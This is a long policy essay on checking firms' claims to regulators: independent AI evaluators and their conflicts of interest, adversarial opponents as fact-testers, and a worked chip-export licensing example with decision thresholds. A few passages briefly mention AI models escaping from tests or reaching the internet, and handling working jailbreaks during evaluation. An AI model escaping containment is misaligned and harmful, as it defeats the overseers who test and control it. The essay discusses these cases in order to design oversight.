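Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to attack its newest models and test their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This choice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, under which evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic admits that the money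 should come from a pool or from government, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet. It plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### A pledge and a bill

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep a promise worded that way and still choose the auditor, pay it and redact its report, so officials can't infer much from a signature.

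According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The bill would go further by requiring the largest frontier developers to retain licensed "independent verification organizations". These organizations would audit how the developers manage risk and would report to federal overseers. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

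States are trying the same idea. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. California's SB 813, which would have let certified developers earn protection from lawsuits, failed this session.

### Should developers choose their verifiers?

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the theory behind these laws. In her "regulatory markets", governments set the safety outcomes and license private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, argues for a version he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned that version into model legislation. They argue that agencies understand AI less well than the laboratories do, and that fixed rules go out of date.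 In their view, private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep their standards current.

The essay from the Institute for Law and AI replies that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, who would then have a financial reason to be lenient. The Gujarat trial supports this reply. Auditors there competed hard for the factories' business, and the price of an audit fell below the cost of measuring anything. The state could withdraw an auditor's certificate, yet 29% of audits were still false. The power to revoke a license is therefore not enough unless somebody rechecks the auditors' work. If certification also protected developers from lawsuits, they would pay more for a lenient verifier.

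The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Unlike a verifier, an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This is an advantage for harms that lead to claims, but a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay, and insurers have little data for setting prices. Insurance also does little about chip diversion, where the damage is to national security and nobody files a claim.

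Hadfield's argument about expertise holds despite the objection, because a government can license private verifiers and still assign them to developers, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. That nonprofit could repeat the tests.

### Contract terms to read first

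Until a law settles these matters, the contract between the firm and the auditor settles them. An official who receives an audit should ask for that contract and for a list of any other business the two do together.

Auditors should sign their reports to BIS as well as to the client, which makes them subject to the export rule against false statements. They also need protection from client lawsuits over honest findings. Rotating auditors helps less when the client chooses each replacement, as factories did in Gujarat, where an auditor could spend only three years at a factory. Because there are few expert AI evaluators, it may be better to rotate the people than the organization.

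The exporter could hire its auditor on either set of terms below.

| Term | Terms to distrust | Terms to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The exporter picks the auditor and can dismiss it | BIS assigns one from an approved list and must agree to any dismissal |
| Pay | A negotiated fee, with hopes of consulting work | A flat fee from a pool funded by all exporters, enough to cover visits to all five data centers |
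| Scope | "A review of the compliance program" | All 1,250 servers on a stated date, with a separate finding on who rents the computing power |
| Access | The exporter supplies the records and the cloud firm picks the sites | The auditor draws the chips, enters every site, interviews staff alone and reports each refusal |
| Publication | The exporter receives the report and decides whether to share it | BIS receives the full report at the same time; the public version lists every redaction and who required it |
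| Liability | The auditor accepts responsibility only to the exporter | The auditor signs to BIS, and the exporter can't sue over honest findings |
| Rotation | The exporter renews the same team each year | BIS assigns a new team every three years, and its members can't join the exporter for two years afterwards |

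## Letting opponents test the claim

An auditor whom BIS assigns and pays has little reason to hide a problem, but also little reason to look beyond the contract. Someone who wants the exporter to lose its license will look wherever the exporter seems weakest. That opponent is as self-interested as the exporter, but an official can still learn a lot by hearing both, as long as the opponent can see the evidence, wants the opposite result and can afford to make the case.

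### Why opposition can bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) asks when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Suppose 200 of the exporter's 10,000 chips are missing, and both the exporter and an opponent know this and can prove it. If the licensing officer believes 300 are missing, the exporter gains by proving the true figure. If the officer believes only 100 are missing, the opponent gains by proving it. Since one of them has a reason to correct either mistake, even a naive officer who believes whatever the parties prove will reach the right number. An officer who hears only the exporter has to know enough to be suspicious of what the exporter leaves out.

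The argument fails if nobody who knows the fact wants the officer to know it. A rival chip maker that sells to the same cloud firm may not want an inquiry into missing chips, because it would threaten its own sales. Frontier developers have a similar reason not to challenge each other, since a lab whose own models have escaped from tests is unlikely to press for a strict ruling on containment.

Rivals may also lack access. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example of two drug companies that can each test only their own drug. If both publish their results, each wins 34% of consumers, because some people who would otherwise buy nothing are persuaded to buy. If neither publishes, each wins 25%. But a company that publishes alone wins only 20% while its rival wins 40%, so neither publishes. If each could test the other's drug, each would gain by publishing what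 it found, and both sets of results could become public. By the same logic, a regulator learns more from letting one developer's engineers test another's containment than from asking each developer to describe its own.

### Paying people to disagree

Someone also has to find the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers an official who can't observe how hard an investigator works and can base pay only on the final decision. Suppose BIS pays one investigator a bonus whenever the evidence changes its decision. An investigator who finds signs of diversion has no reason to look for an innocent explanation, because finding one would cancel the bonus. If BIS hires one advocate for each side and pays whoever prevails, both have a reason to keep searching. Two opposed advocates therefore produce more information than one neutral investigator, or the same information for less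 money.

The result depends on tying experts' pay to the outcome. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, studied experts who care about what the official believes but whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome. Adding an expert, even an opposed one, made each of them search less, because each expected the others' findings to correct some of the official's mistakes. An official may do better with one biased expert who searches hard than with several who search less.

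Unequal budgets also distort the evidence. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, point out that when the parties investigate, their wealth limits their spending. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial decision as based on the most favorable evidence from each side. Suppose each study of the missing chips is typically off by 100 in either direction. The exporter can afford 20 studies and submits the lowest figure, while the opponent can afford two and submits the higher. On average, the exporter's figure will be about 187 too low and the opponent's about 56 too high, so an officer who splits the difference will be about 65 too low. With equal budgets, the errors would cancel on average.

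### Hearing both sides or investigating alone

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who relies on their own investigation (an inquisitorial procedure). Shin assumed that the parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it. He found that hearing the parties is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof in the way that reveals the most information.

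In a simplified example, half of 1,000 exporters are missing chips. An exporter with all its chips can prove it 80% of the time, and an opponent can prove that chips are missing 30% of the time. If neither side proves anything, the officer should rule against the exporter, because an honest exporter would usually have proof. The officer then wrongly refuses 100 honest exporters and makes no other mistakes. An officer who investigates alone and learns the truth 55% of the time (the average of 80% and 30%) has to guess in the other 450 cases and gets about 225 of them wrong.

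The example's result depends on its even starting odds. If only 18% of the exporters were missing chips, hearing the parties would lead to at least 126 mistakes, compared with 81 from the officer's own investigation.

Shin also warned that the result might not hold if parties could falsify evidence. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) confirmed this with a model in which each side can lie but loses more the bigger the lie. There, the official does better by investigating alone if the investigation is reliable enough. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) found that adding an opposed source helps the decision-maker if that source would lose enough by lying. An official should therefore hold the opponent to the same duty of candor as the firm, which the export rule on false statements already allows.

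### What happened in the laboratory

In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had people answer two-choice math questions from a college entrance test, with 60 seconds for each. Participants won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each question, the experimenters picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained if the remaining participants answered correctly and the second gained if they didn't, but nobody else knew which expert was which. Each expert then told the participants an answer, and was free to lie.

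The listeners did better than people who worked alone, although theory predicted they would ignore both experts. This was mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth and listeners sensibly trusted them when they agreed. A penalty for lying or a threat of verification often helped further, and small penalties could work as well as large ones. Listeners also improved when the experts could exchange reasons, even though the experts then always disagreed. This supports asking both sides for reasons as well as conclusions. But a follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), found that competing experts alone did not bring unsophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones, so an agency still needs staff who can follow the argument.

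*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested a situation closer to a regulator's. Judges answered hard questions about stories they could not read. In some sessions, two people who had the story argued for opposite answers and could quote from it. In others, one person who had the story argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one advocate. However, both debaters had the full text, while an outsider challenging an AI firm's claim would start without the firm's information.

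Neither experiment compared opponents with a neutral investigator, but Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues did in 2000. They used mock civil disputes in which one party had a damaging fact to hide. When the other party knew nothing about the fact, a decision-maker who questioned the parties uncovered it more often than the parties did by questioning each other, but the reverse was true when the other party had some clue. This is the strongest laboratory evidence that opponents' access to information affects how well they can test a claim.

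Officials may also reason badly when the facts stay hidden. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that people did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin's theory requires. Those who heard opposing parties were more inclined to divide the money equally. A regulator who did that would reward whichever side made the more extreme claim.

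### Opponents in existing procedures

State utility commissions routinely let opponents test a company's claims. When an electric company wants to raise its prices, it files its costs and forecasts. Consumer groups and large customers then join the case as intervenors, outsiders with the rights of a party. They send the company written questions, which it has to answer, and file testimony from their own accountants and engineers. The company replies, the two sides cross-examine each other's witnesses, and the commission rules on the disputed costs in writing.

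California makes a utility pay the reasonable costs of a group that intervenes in a case if the group made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utility recovers the money from its customers. This resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's outcome-based pay, except that a group can earn it by improving the decision without winning the case. The group has to cover its own costs until the commission rules, which is hard on small organizations. Many rate cases also end in a settlement, so the commission never decides which side was right about the facts.

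In merger reviews, competition agencies send questions to the merging companies' rivals and customers, who often know the technology well. In the European procedure, the Commission sets out its objections in writing, gives the companies access to its file with other firms' secrets removed, hears their reply and publishes a reasoned decision. Officials have to interpret rivals' complaints carefully, because a rival that objects may fear a more efficient competitor. If the merger would raise prices, the rival could raise its own too. Its documents and technical facts are more useful than its opinion of the merger. In the WhatsApp case, the outsiders who correctly contradicted Facebook couldn't inspect its systems to prove their point.

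The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses advisory committees of experts who have no stake in the result. Before a committee meets, the company and the FDA's reviewers usually each publish an analysis of the drug. At the meeting, both present their case, the experts question them, members of the public speak, and the committee votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, and it disagreed with about 22% of recommendations between 2008 and 2015, usually taking a stricter position.

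The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab showed how this procedure can fail. In 2020 the FDA and the drug's maker, Biogen, wrote a joint briefing document, so the agency was no longer clearly testing the company's case. An FDA statistician dissented in the same document. Ten of the 11 committee members voted against treating the one favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in 2021, and three committee members resigned. The public knew what the agency had overruled only because the dissent and the votes were on record.

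### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the science court, for settling disputed scientific facts. A presidential advisory task force drew up a trial version in 1976. Advocates for each side would list their factual claims, and their opponents would accept or challenge each one. Scientists from neighboring fields would hear evidence and cross-examination on the challenged claims, then publish what they considered established, without recommending a policy.

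The federal government never held a science court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the values, since whoever chose the questions could shape the result. They also feared that a courtroom would reward debating skill, exaggerate disagreements and give a provisional finding too much authority. Minnesota's governor proposed a science court in the late 1970s for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the farmers and the utilities could not agree on terms. Besides the health effects, the farmers disputed whether anyone needed the line and whether it was fair to run it across their land.

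These objections are much weaker for a narrow claim. Whether a test machine had a route to the internet on a given morning is a question of fact, which opponents can argue about without settling what risk society should accept. A broad claim such as "our model is safe" would face all the difficulties that Kantrowitz did.

### A 45-day procedure for the exporter

BIS could borrow from each of these models. In the invented example, the exporter wants to sell the same cloud firm another $200 million of chips.

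| Step | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | BIS tells a list of vetted opponents which claims it will test: that no chips are missing, and that no barred company rents their computing power |
| Funded opponent | 5 | BIS appoints a former customs investigator for $150,000, plus $25,000 for each material error that it confirms |
| Access | 10 | Under a protective order, she reads the delivery records, inspection notes and electricity bills at BIS, and the customer list at the cloud firm's office |
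| Written questions | 20 | She sends the exporter up to 15 questions, each tied to a document |
| Reply | 30 | The exporter answers every question, under the rule against false statements |
| Reasoned finding | 45 | BIS rules on each disputed point and gives its reasons |

A protective order lets named people read confidential material for one case and penalizes any other use. The Commerce Department already issues such orders in disputes over unfairly priced imports. Lawyers for American manufacturers may read a foreign competitor's cost figures but can't show them to their clients. If a lawyer leaks the figures, the department can bar that lawyer from its cases. Export law keeps license applications confidential unless the Commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. BIS would therefore probably need such a finding, or a change in the law, before it could let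 an outsider read an application.

The opponent notices that a hall at data center 3, built for 250 servers, draws only enough power for 200. The exporter replies that the other 50 were off for repairs and supplies repair records for 40 of them. BIS accepts the explanation for those 40 and sends an engineer to look for the remaining ten, which should hold 80 chips.

She also finds that the largest customer shares an address with a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The exporter says it doesn't know who owns the customer. BIS puts the burden of proof on the exporter, which could have demanded the ownership records before selling, and finds that the exporter hasn't shown who rents the computing power.

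Fluet and Lanzi (2026) show in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* why the exporter needs a chance to reply. In their model, cross-examination without a reply only shifts the official's errors from wrongly believing a party to wrongly disbelieving it. It also discourages the parties from gathering evidence, which makes decisions worse overall. If the party can reply, the official makes fewer mistakes with the same evidence, although the party may still gather less. BIS should therefore require the exporter to run a minimum number of checks before the procedure starts.

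Suppose that 180 of 1,000 exporters are missing chips. Opponents raise correct objections against 108 of them and mistaken objections against 41 of the 820 honest exporters. If BIS decided at that point, about 72% of the exporters facing an objection would be missing chips. Suppose the replies then rebut 35 of the mistaken objections and ten of the correct ones. Of the 104 exporters still facing an objection, about 94% are missing chips, compared with about 9% of the other 896.

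BIS should not rely on an opponent to check something it can count itself, because a random check by a BIS engineer would be more conclusive. Opponents are more useful for claims that inspection cannot settle, such as who rents the computing power or whether a developer chose a misleading test.

### Whistleblowers, journalists and short sellers

A whistleblower inside the firm can also act as an opponent, often with better access than an appointed one but much more to lose. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.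 A network technician who noticed that a test machine was online might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

None of these laws would help a warehouse worker at the exporter's foreign customer. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, proposed paying people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Rewards like these could reach people whom American law can't protect, but they also give informants a reason to exaggerate. An official should ask how the informant knows and request the serial number, log entry or email that would confirm the claim.

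Journalists can collect accounts from people who would never approach an agency, and newspapers raised doubts about Megaspeed well before the US government gave its own account. Journalists benefit from a striking story, but they also have a reputation for accuracy to protect. Officials usually can't question an anonymous source, and five articles may all depend on the same source. News reports therefore work best as leads that help officials decide which records to demand.

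Short sellers borrow a company's shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back for less. They can afford months of research, some of it excellent. In 2020 the short seller Hindenburg Research alleged that Nikola, a maker of electric trucks, had filmed a truck rolling downhill to make it look as if it worked. Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power. A jury convicted Nikola's founder of fraud in 2022, though President Trump later pardoned him.

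But a short seller can profit from a false report if the share price falls before anyone disproves it. Officials should discount a short seller's claims as they discount the firm's. That includes the allegation of large Chinese revenues that Warren cited, along with the smuggling indictments, in her Senate Banking Committee letter to Nvidia. Suppose a short seller would accuse the exporter 60% of the time if chips were missing and 30% of the time if none were. The accusation alone would raise the officer's estimate that chips were missing from 18% to only about 31%. A photograph of one of the exporter's serial plates in Shenzhen would be much stronger evidence, because BIS could compare the number with the delivery records.

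### Delay, leaks and manufactured doubt

A 45-day procedure need not add much delay if it runs alongside BIS's ordinary review, which already takes about two months. If it did add the full 45 days, postponing $100 million of profit would cost the exporter about $1.2 million at a 10% annual rate. That is far more than the opponent's fee but small compared with the order. The procedure would be absurd for a $50,000 shipment, and BIS couldn't run it for every application. BIS should reserve it for large sales in which the disputed claim could change the decision.

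The risk of leaks is harder to estimate. A protective order can deter a lawyer who wants to keep practicing, but not a spy, and each additional reader adds some risk. When a test involves a model's weights or a working jailbreak, the opponent should write the test and government staff should run it, so that the opponent never handles the material.

Opponents can also create doubt where little exists. A 1969 tobacco company memo read, "Doubt is our product." Firms can use the same tactic against their critics. *Merchants of Doubt*, by Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, models industry-backed groups that try to discredit nongovernmental organizations. Either side can also overwhelm the other with documents, and an overworked official may stop reading them. In an experiment that Boudreau and McCubbins cite, 97% of people chose to hear information from others when it was free, 50% when it cost a little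 and only 4% when it cost more.

The limit of 15 questions helps keep the volume down. BIS should also reject any objection that doesn't name a fact in dispute and the evidence that would settle it. "The exporter's methods raise concerns" would fail that test, while "ten servers at data center 3 have no repair record" would pass. BIS can drop an opponent from the list for repeatedly raising points that the records plainly contradict.

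## Deciding when doubt remains

Even after a search, an inspection and an opponent's questions, the licensing officer in the invented example can't be certain that the cloud firm still has all its chips. Refusing every uncertain application would almost stop exports of advanced chips, and approving them all would make the checks pointless. How much doubt the officer should accept depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do and how much a wrong refusal would do.

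### The 9% threshold

Suppose licensing a buyer that diverts chips causes 100 units of harm and refusing an honest buyer causes 10. If the chance of diversion is p, the expected harm is 100p from licensing and 10(1 − p) from refusing. The two are equal when p is 10/110, or about 9%. The officer should license when p is below that figure and refuse when it is above.

The officer put the chance that 200 of the 10,000 chips were missing at 18% after the bare assurance, 6% after the exporter's own search under penalty, and 1% after a BIS engineer's clean random sample. The bare assurance therefore fails, and the other two pass. The officer used missing chips as a sign of what the buyer will do with the next order. A buyer that has lost none so far might still divert chips later, so the real chances of diversion are somewhat higher.

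The officer should refuse the license if the exporter's assurance is the only evidence. Of 1,000 such exporters, 820 would be honest, so refusing them all would cause a loss of 8,200 units, or 8.2 per application. If BIS inspected first and licensed every exporter that passed, it would mistakenly license about nine whose chips were missing, for a loss of 900 units, or 0.9 per application. Inspecting would therefore reduce the loss by about 7.3 units per application, before counting the cost of the inspection. If 5% of honest exporters failed because of a misfiled server, the reduction would still be about 6.9 units.

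If the total cost of a wrongful refusal were the exporter's $100 million profit on the new order, one unit would be worth $10 million and the inspection about $73 million. The true figure is lower because the exporter could sell some of the chips to other buyers, but it would still far exceed the cost of sending an engineer.

The next table keeps the cost of refusing an honest buyer at 10 and varies the cost of diversion.

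| Cost of licensing a buyer that diverts | License below | Bare assurance (18%) | Sworn search (6%) | Clean sample (1%) | Value of inspecting after the bare assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | License | License | License | 3.4 |
| 50 | 17% | Refuse | License | License | 7.8 |
| 100 | 9% | Refuse | License | License | 7.3 |
| 200 | 5% | Refuse | Refuse | License | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, narrowly | 0 |

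In the last row, the inspection is worthless because the officer would refuse even after a clean result. A check is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. An inspection of 500 chips would be worth about 8.2 units in that row, because almost no exporter missing 200 chips would pass it.

The exporter will argue that the harm from a refusal is greater than 10, perhaps because Chinese chip makers would win the business. Security officials will argue that the harm from diversion is far greater than 100. They don't have to agree on an exact figure, since the three decisions are the same for any diversion harm between 50 and 150. The ratio between the two harms is a political judgment about security and trade, so the agency's leaders should set it before anyone sees the application.

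### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A 9% threshold puts a heavy burden on the exporter, which has to persuade the officer that the chance of no diversion is at least 91%. If BIS instead had to show that diversion was more likely than not, the exporter would get its license on its assurance alone.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the firm is that it holds the evidence and can usually produce more at the lowest cost. The firm also profits from the approval. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to prove that a new drug works before they sell it. Under the chemicals law of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it, often without the maker's data. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses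 of asbestos, and an appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991.

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the state is that some claims are impossible to prove. No exporter can show that nobody will ever misuse its chips. Small firms also find proof harder to afford, and an agency that never has to prove anything can easily refuse a company it dislikes. This argument is strongest when the state wants to punish a firm or take away something it already has. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, if the burden had been on the company, Anthropic would have had to prove that it would never tamper with a future model, although the government had not explained how the company could tamper with the current one.

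The firm should therefore bear the burden of proof when it asks for permission and holds the evidence, and the state should bear it when it wants to impose a penalty. An 18% chance of diversion is a good reason to refuse a license, but it is far too weak to justify fining the exporter $400 million. Once the exporter has produced what the agency asked for, the officer should have to name a specific gap in the evidence before refusing the license.

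The Bureau of Industry and Security already divides the burden in roughly this way for some sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter of chips such as Nvidia's H200 gets case-by-case review only if it certifies a list of facts or promises to certify them before shipping.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An officer can approve a refused export license next month but can't recover chips already shipped to Shenzhen. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice should have to meet a higher standard when better information is expected, because acting now gives up the chance to use that information.

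A claim that passes the threshold may still deserve a check first if the check adds little expected loss, as the exporter's own search shows. At a 6% chance of diversion, licensing has an expected loss of 6 units, compared with 9.4 for a permanent refusal. If the officer waited 45 days for an inspection, the expected loss would fall to about 0.4 units, including about 0.1 for the delay.

If the harm is reversible, the officer can accept much more doubt. Suppose the exporter wanted to rent out computing power from its own American data center, and could cut off a bad customer before it did more than 5 units of harm. The threshold would rise to 67%, and the exporter's assurance alone would be enough. By contrast, a developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and regulators cannot recall the copies.

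Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if hackers break into a hospital that a withheld model could have protected. Refusing whenever there is doubt is therefore a poor rule, even for irreversible choices. But if a model could help someone cause a catastrophe such as a pandemic, any estimate of the harm would be little more than a guess, so an agency can reasonably set a maximum acceptable probability for such a catastrophe, whatever the commercial benefit.

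### Choices between yes and no

Reducing the size of a license does not always help. If BIS approves a tenth of the order, the harm from either mistake falls by nine-tenths, so the threshold stays at 9%. A limit helps when harm grows faster than quantity, as it may with AI chips, because training an advanced model takes many of them at once. BIS's November 2026 rule partly reflects this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the control on renting to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. That is roughly 750 H200s. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading the work over several buildings.

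An expiry date is useful when regulators are unsure whether the facts will change. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK hynix now receive annual licenses in place of a standing approval that expired. The companies have to plan around a yearly decision, but BIS can now end the permission without proving that something has gone wrong. Expiry dates do little good if officials renew permissions automatically.

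Some claims can't be checked today, but someone would probably notice later if they became false. The agency can make such a claim a condition of the license, so that permission ends if the claim stops being true. The November rule has a similar condition. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), if a data center that lawfully received chips later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original sale. The condition should name an event that an inspector can observe, rather than a general assurance such as "the cloud firm will remain trustworthy."

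A bond, which is money the firm forfeits if its claim proves false, is useful when the doubt is about something the firm privately knows. Suppose the exporter posts $50 million and loses it if a random check of 150 chips next year finds any missing. An exporter that expects to lose 200 chips faces a 95% chance of forfeiting the money, while an honest one pays only for the financing, perhaps $1 million. Refusing to post the bond would therefore suggest that the exporter expects chips to go missing. American coal companies have had to post bonds since 1977 to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. But some states accepted large companies' own promises in place of a bond, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A bond also can't bring back a diverted chip, so it should supplement inspection.

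Staged release is suitable when only experience can resolve the doubt. California gives driverless-car companies separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. This let it suspend Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 while still allowing the company to test with drivers. In the exporter's case, BIS could release a quarter of the order and inspect before releasing the rest. If BIS has only the exporter's assurance to go on, this has an expected loss of about 5.2 units, compared with 8.2 for refusing and 0.9 for inspecting before any chips leave. BIS should therefore release the order in stages when it can't inspect first.

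Monitoring suits doubts about conduct that continues after approval, such as whom a firm rents its chips to. American coal-fired power plants measure their sulfur dioxide emissions continuously and report them to the government. If a monitor fails, the plant must fill the gap with an estimate, which gets higher as the monitor becomes less reliable, so the plant gains nothing by letting it break. An agency that tracks chips could likewise treat a chip that has sent no signal for weeks as missing until the owner produces it.

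The January rule on H200s combines several of these tools. For any chip it covers, China may receive at most half the computing power that American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test a sample that it chooses from every shipment. The laboratory can't own a stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can reject the laboratory at any time. But the tests cover only the chips' performance, which any buyer can measure. It is harder to verify who will use the chips remotely, and for that the exporter passes on the buyer's list of users and description of its customer checks.

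BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It estimated that the rule would bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes for each application. That is too little time to investigate a data center's customers, though such estimates are often a formality.

### What American courts require

A company that loses, or a rival that objects to an approval, may challenge a regulator's decision in court. Judges first ask whether the law gave the agency the power it used, and Bolinder (2026) says they may not skip this step. Since 2024, judges have decided such legal questions without deferring to the agency. They then ask whether the agency reasoned properly from the facts.

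The leading case on agencies' reasoning is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). In 1977 the federal road-safety agency ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, and expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly a kind that drivers could detach and leave off. The agency concluded that the rule might save few lives and canceled it.

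The Court found this arbitrary. An agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". This agency had treated the companies' plans as fixed, although it could have considered requiring airbags. The Court also said that an agency can't justify a decision merely by declaring the facts uncertain. Judges may not supply a reason the agency never gave, so officials have to write down their reasons when they make the decision.

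The record must also support those reasons. In a dispute over a tax whistleblower's reward, the D.C. Circuit (2026) reversed a decision in favor of the Internal Revenue Service. The agency had said it would not have used certain tainted information in its audits for 2013 to 2017, but the record it gave the court contained very little about those years.

Courts are more lenient about predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. Nobody could verify this, but the Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The commission had disclosed the main uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and balanced it with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The Court said that judges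 should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science rather than "simple findings of fact".

A court will probably accept an agency's careful prediction about whether an AI model could help build a weapon next year. It is likely to be less patient if the agency could have checked a simple fact, such as whether 1,250 servers are in five buildings, by counting and didn't. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) discusses how deference on technical matters fits with the stricter review that courts apply when constitutional rights are at stake. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech raised that problem.

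The Supreme Court strengthened courts' deference to federal agencies in May 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages, which didn't examine in detail the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) records an 8–0 judgment for the board. The majority told courts to accept an agency's choices about what to study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness", and said that a flaw in the study would not necessarily cancel the approval.

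Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, objects that Congress passed the environmental law partly because it feared that industries might capture their regulators. The same worry applies to the Commerce Department, which both promotes and restricts American exports. The decision interprets a law about environmental studies, so agencies shouldn't assume that it lets them rely on thin evidence elsewhere.

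Decisions on ordinary chip licenses are mostly exempt from this kind of review. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts BIS's work from the usual rules on judicial review, with narrow exceptions. An exporter could still bring a constitutional claim, but it probably couldn't win by arguing that BIS had explained a refusal badly. BIS officers should write down their reasons anyway, because Congress may ask for them and the next officer will need them. Since there is little threat of a lawsuit, the agency's own supervisors have to make sure officers do this.

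The European Commission has a treaty duty to give reasons for its decisions, and EU courts review its complex technical judgments mainly for obvious error. But in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. In *Pfizer* (2002), a lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the science was unsettled, but warned that officials can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. EU judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act.

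### A model decision record

In the example, the engineer's sample was clean, but the exporter could not show who owned the cloud firm's largest customer. The officer's record might read:

> The exporter claims that all 10,000 chips are in the cloud firm's five data centers and that no barred company rents their computing power. From January 11 to 15, 2027, our engineer drew 150 chips at random from the delivery records and found all 150. The exporter has not shown who owns the firm's largest customer. We assume that the delivery records are complete and that nobody moved chips between sites during the visit. The inspection would probably have missed a loss of 40 chips. We put the chance that 200 are missing at about 1%, below our limit of 9%. We license a quarter of the $200 million order for 12 months, provided that the largest customer gets no access to these chips until it proves who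 owns it. We considered approving the full order, but we could not recover the chips if that customer turned out to be a barred company. We also considered refusing, but the remaining doubt concerns one customer, which the condition excludes. We would reopen the matter if a chip failed to answer location checks for 14 days, a data center closed, an inspection was refused, the largest customer's access changed, or one of these serial numbers was found elsewhere.

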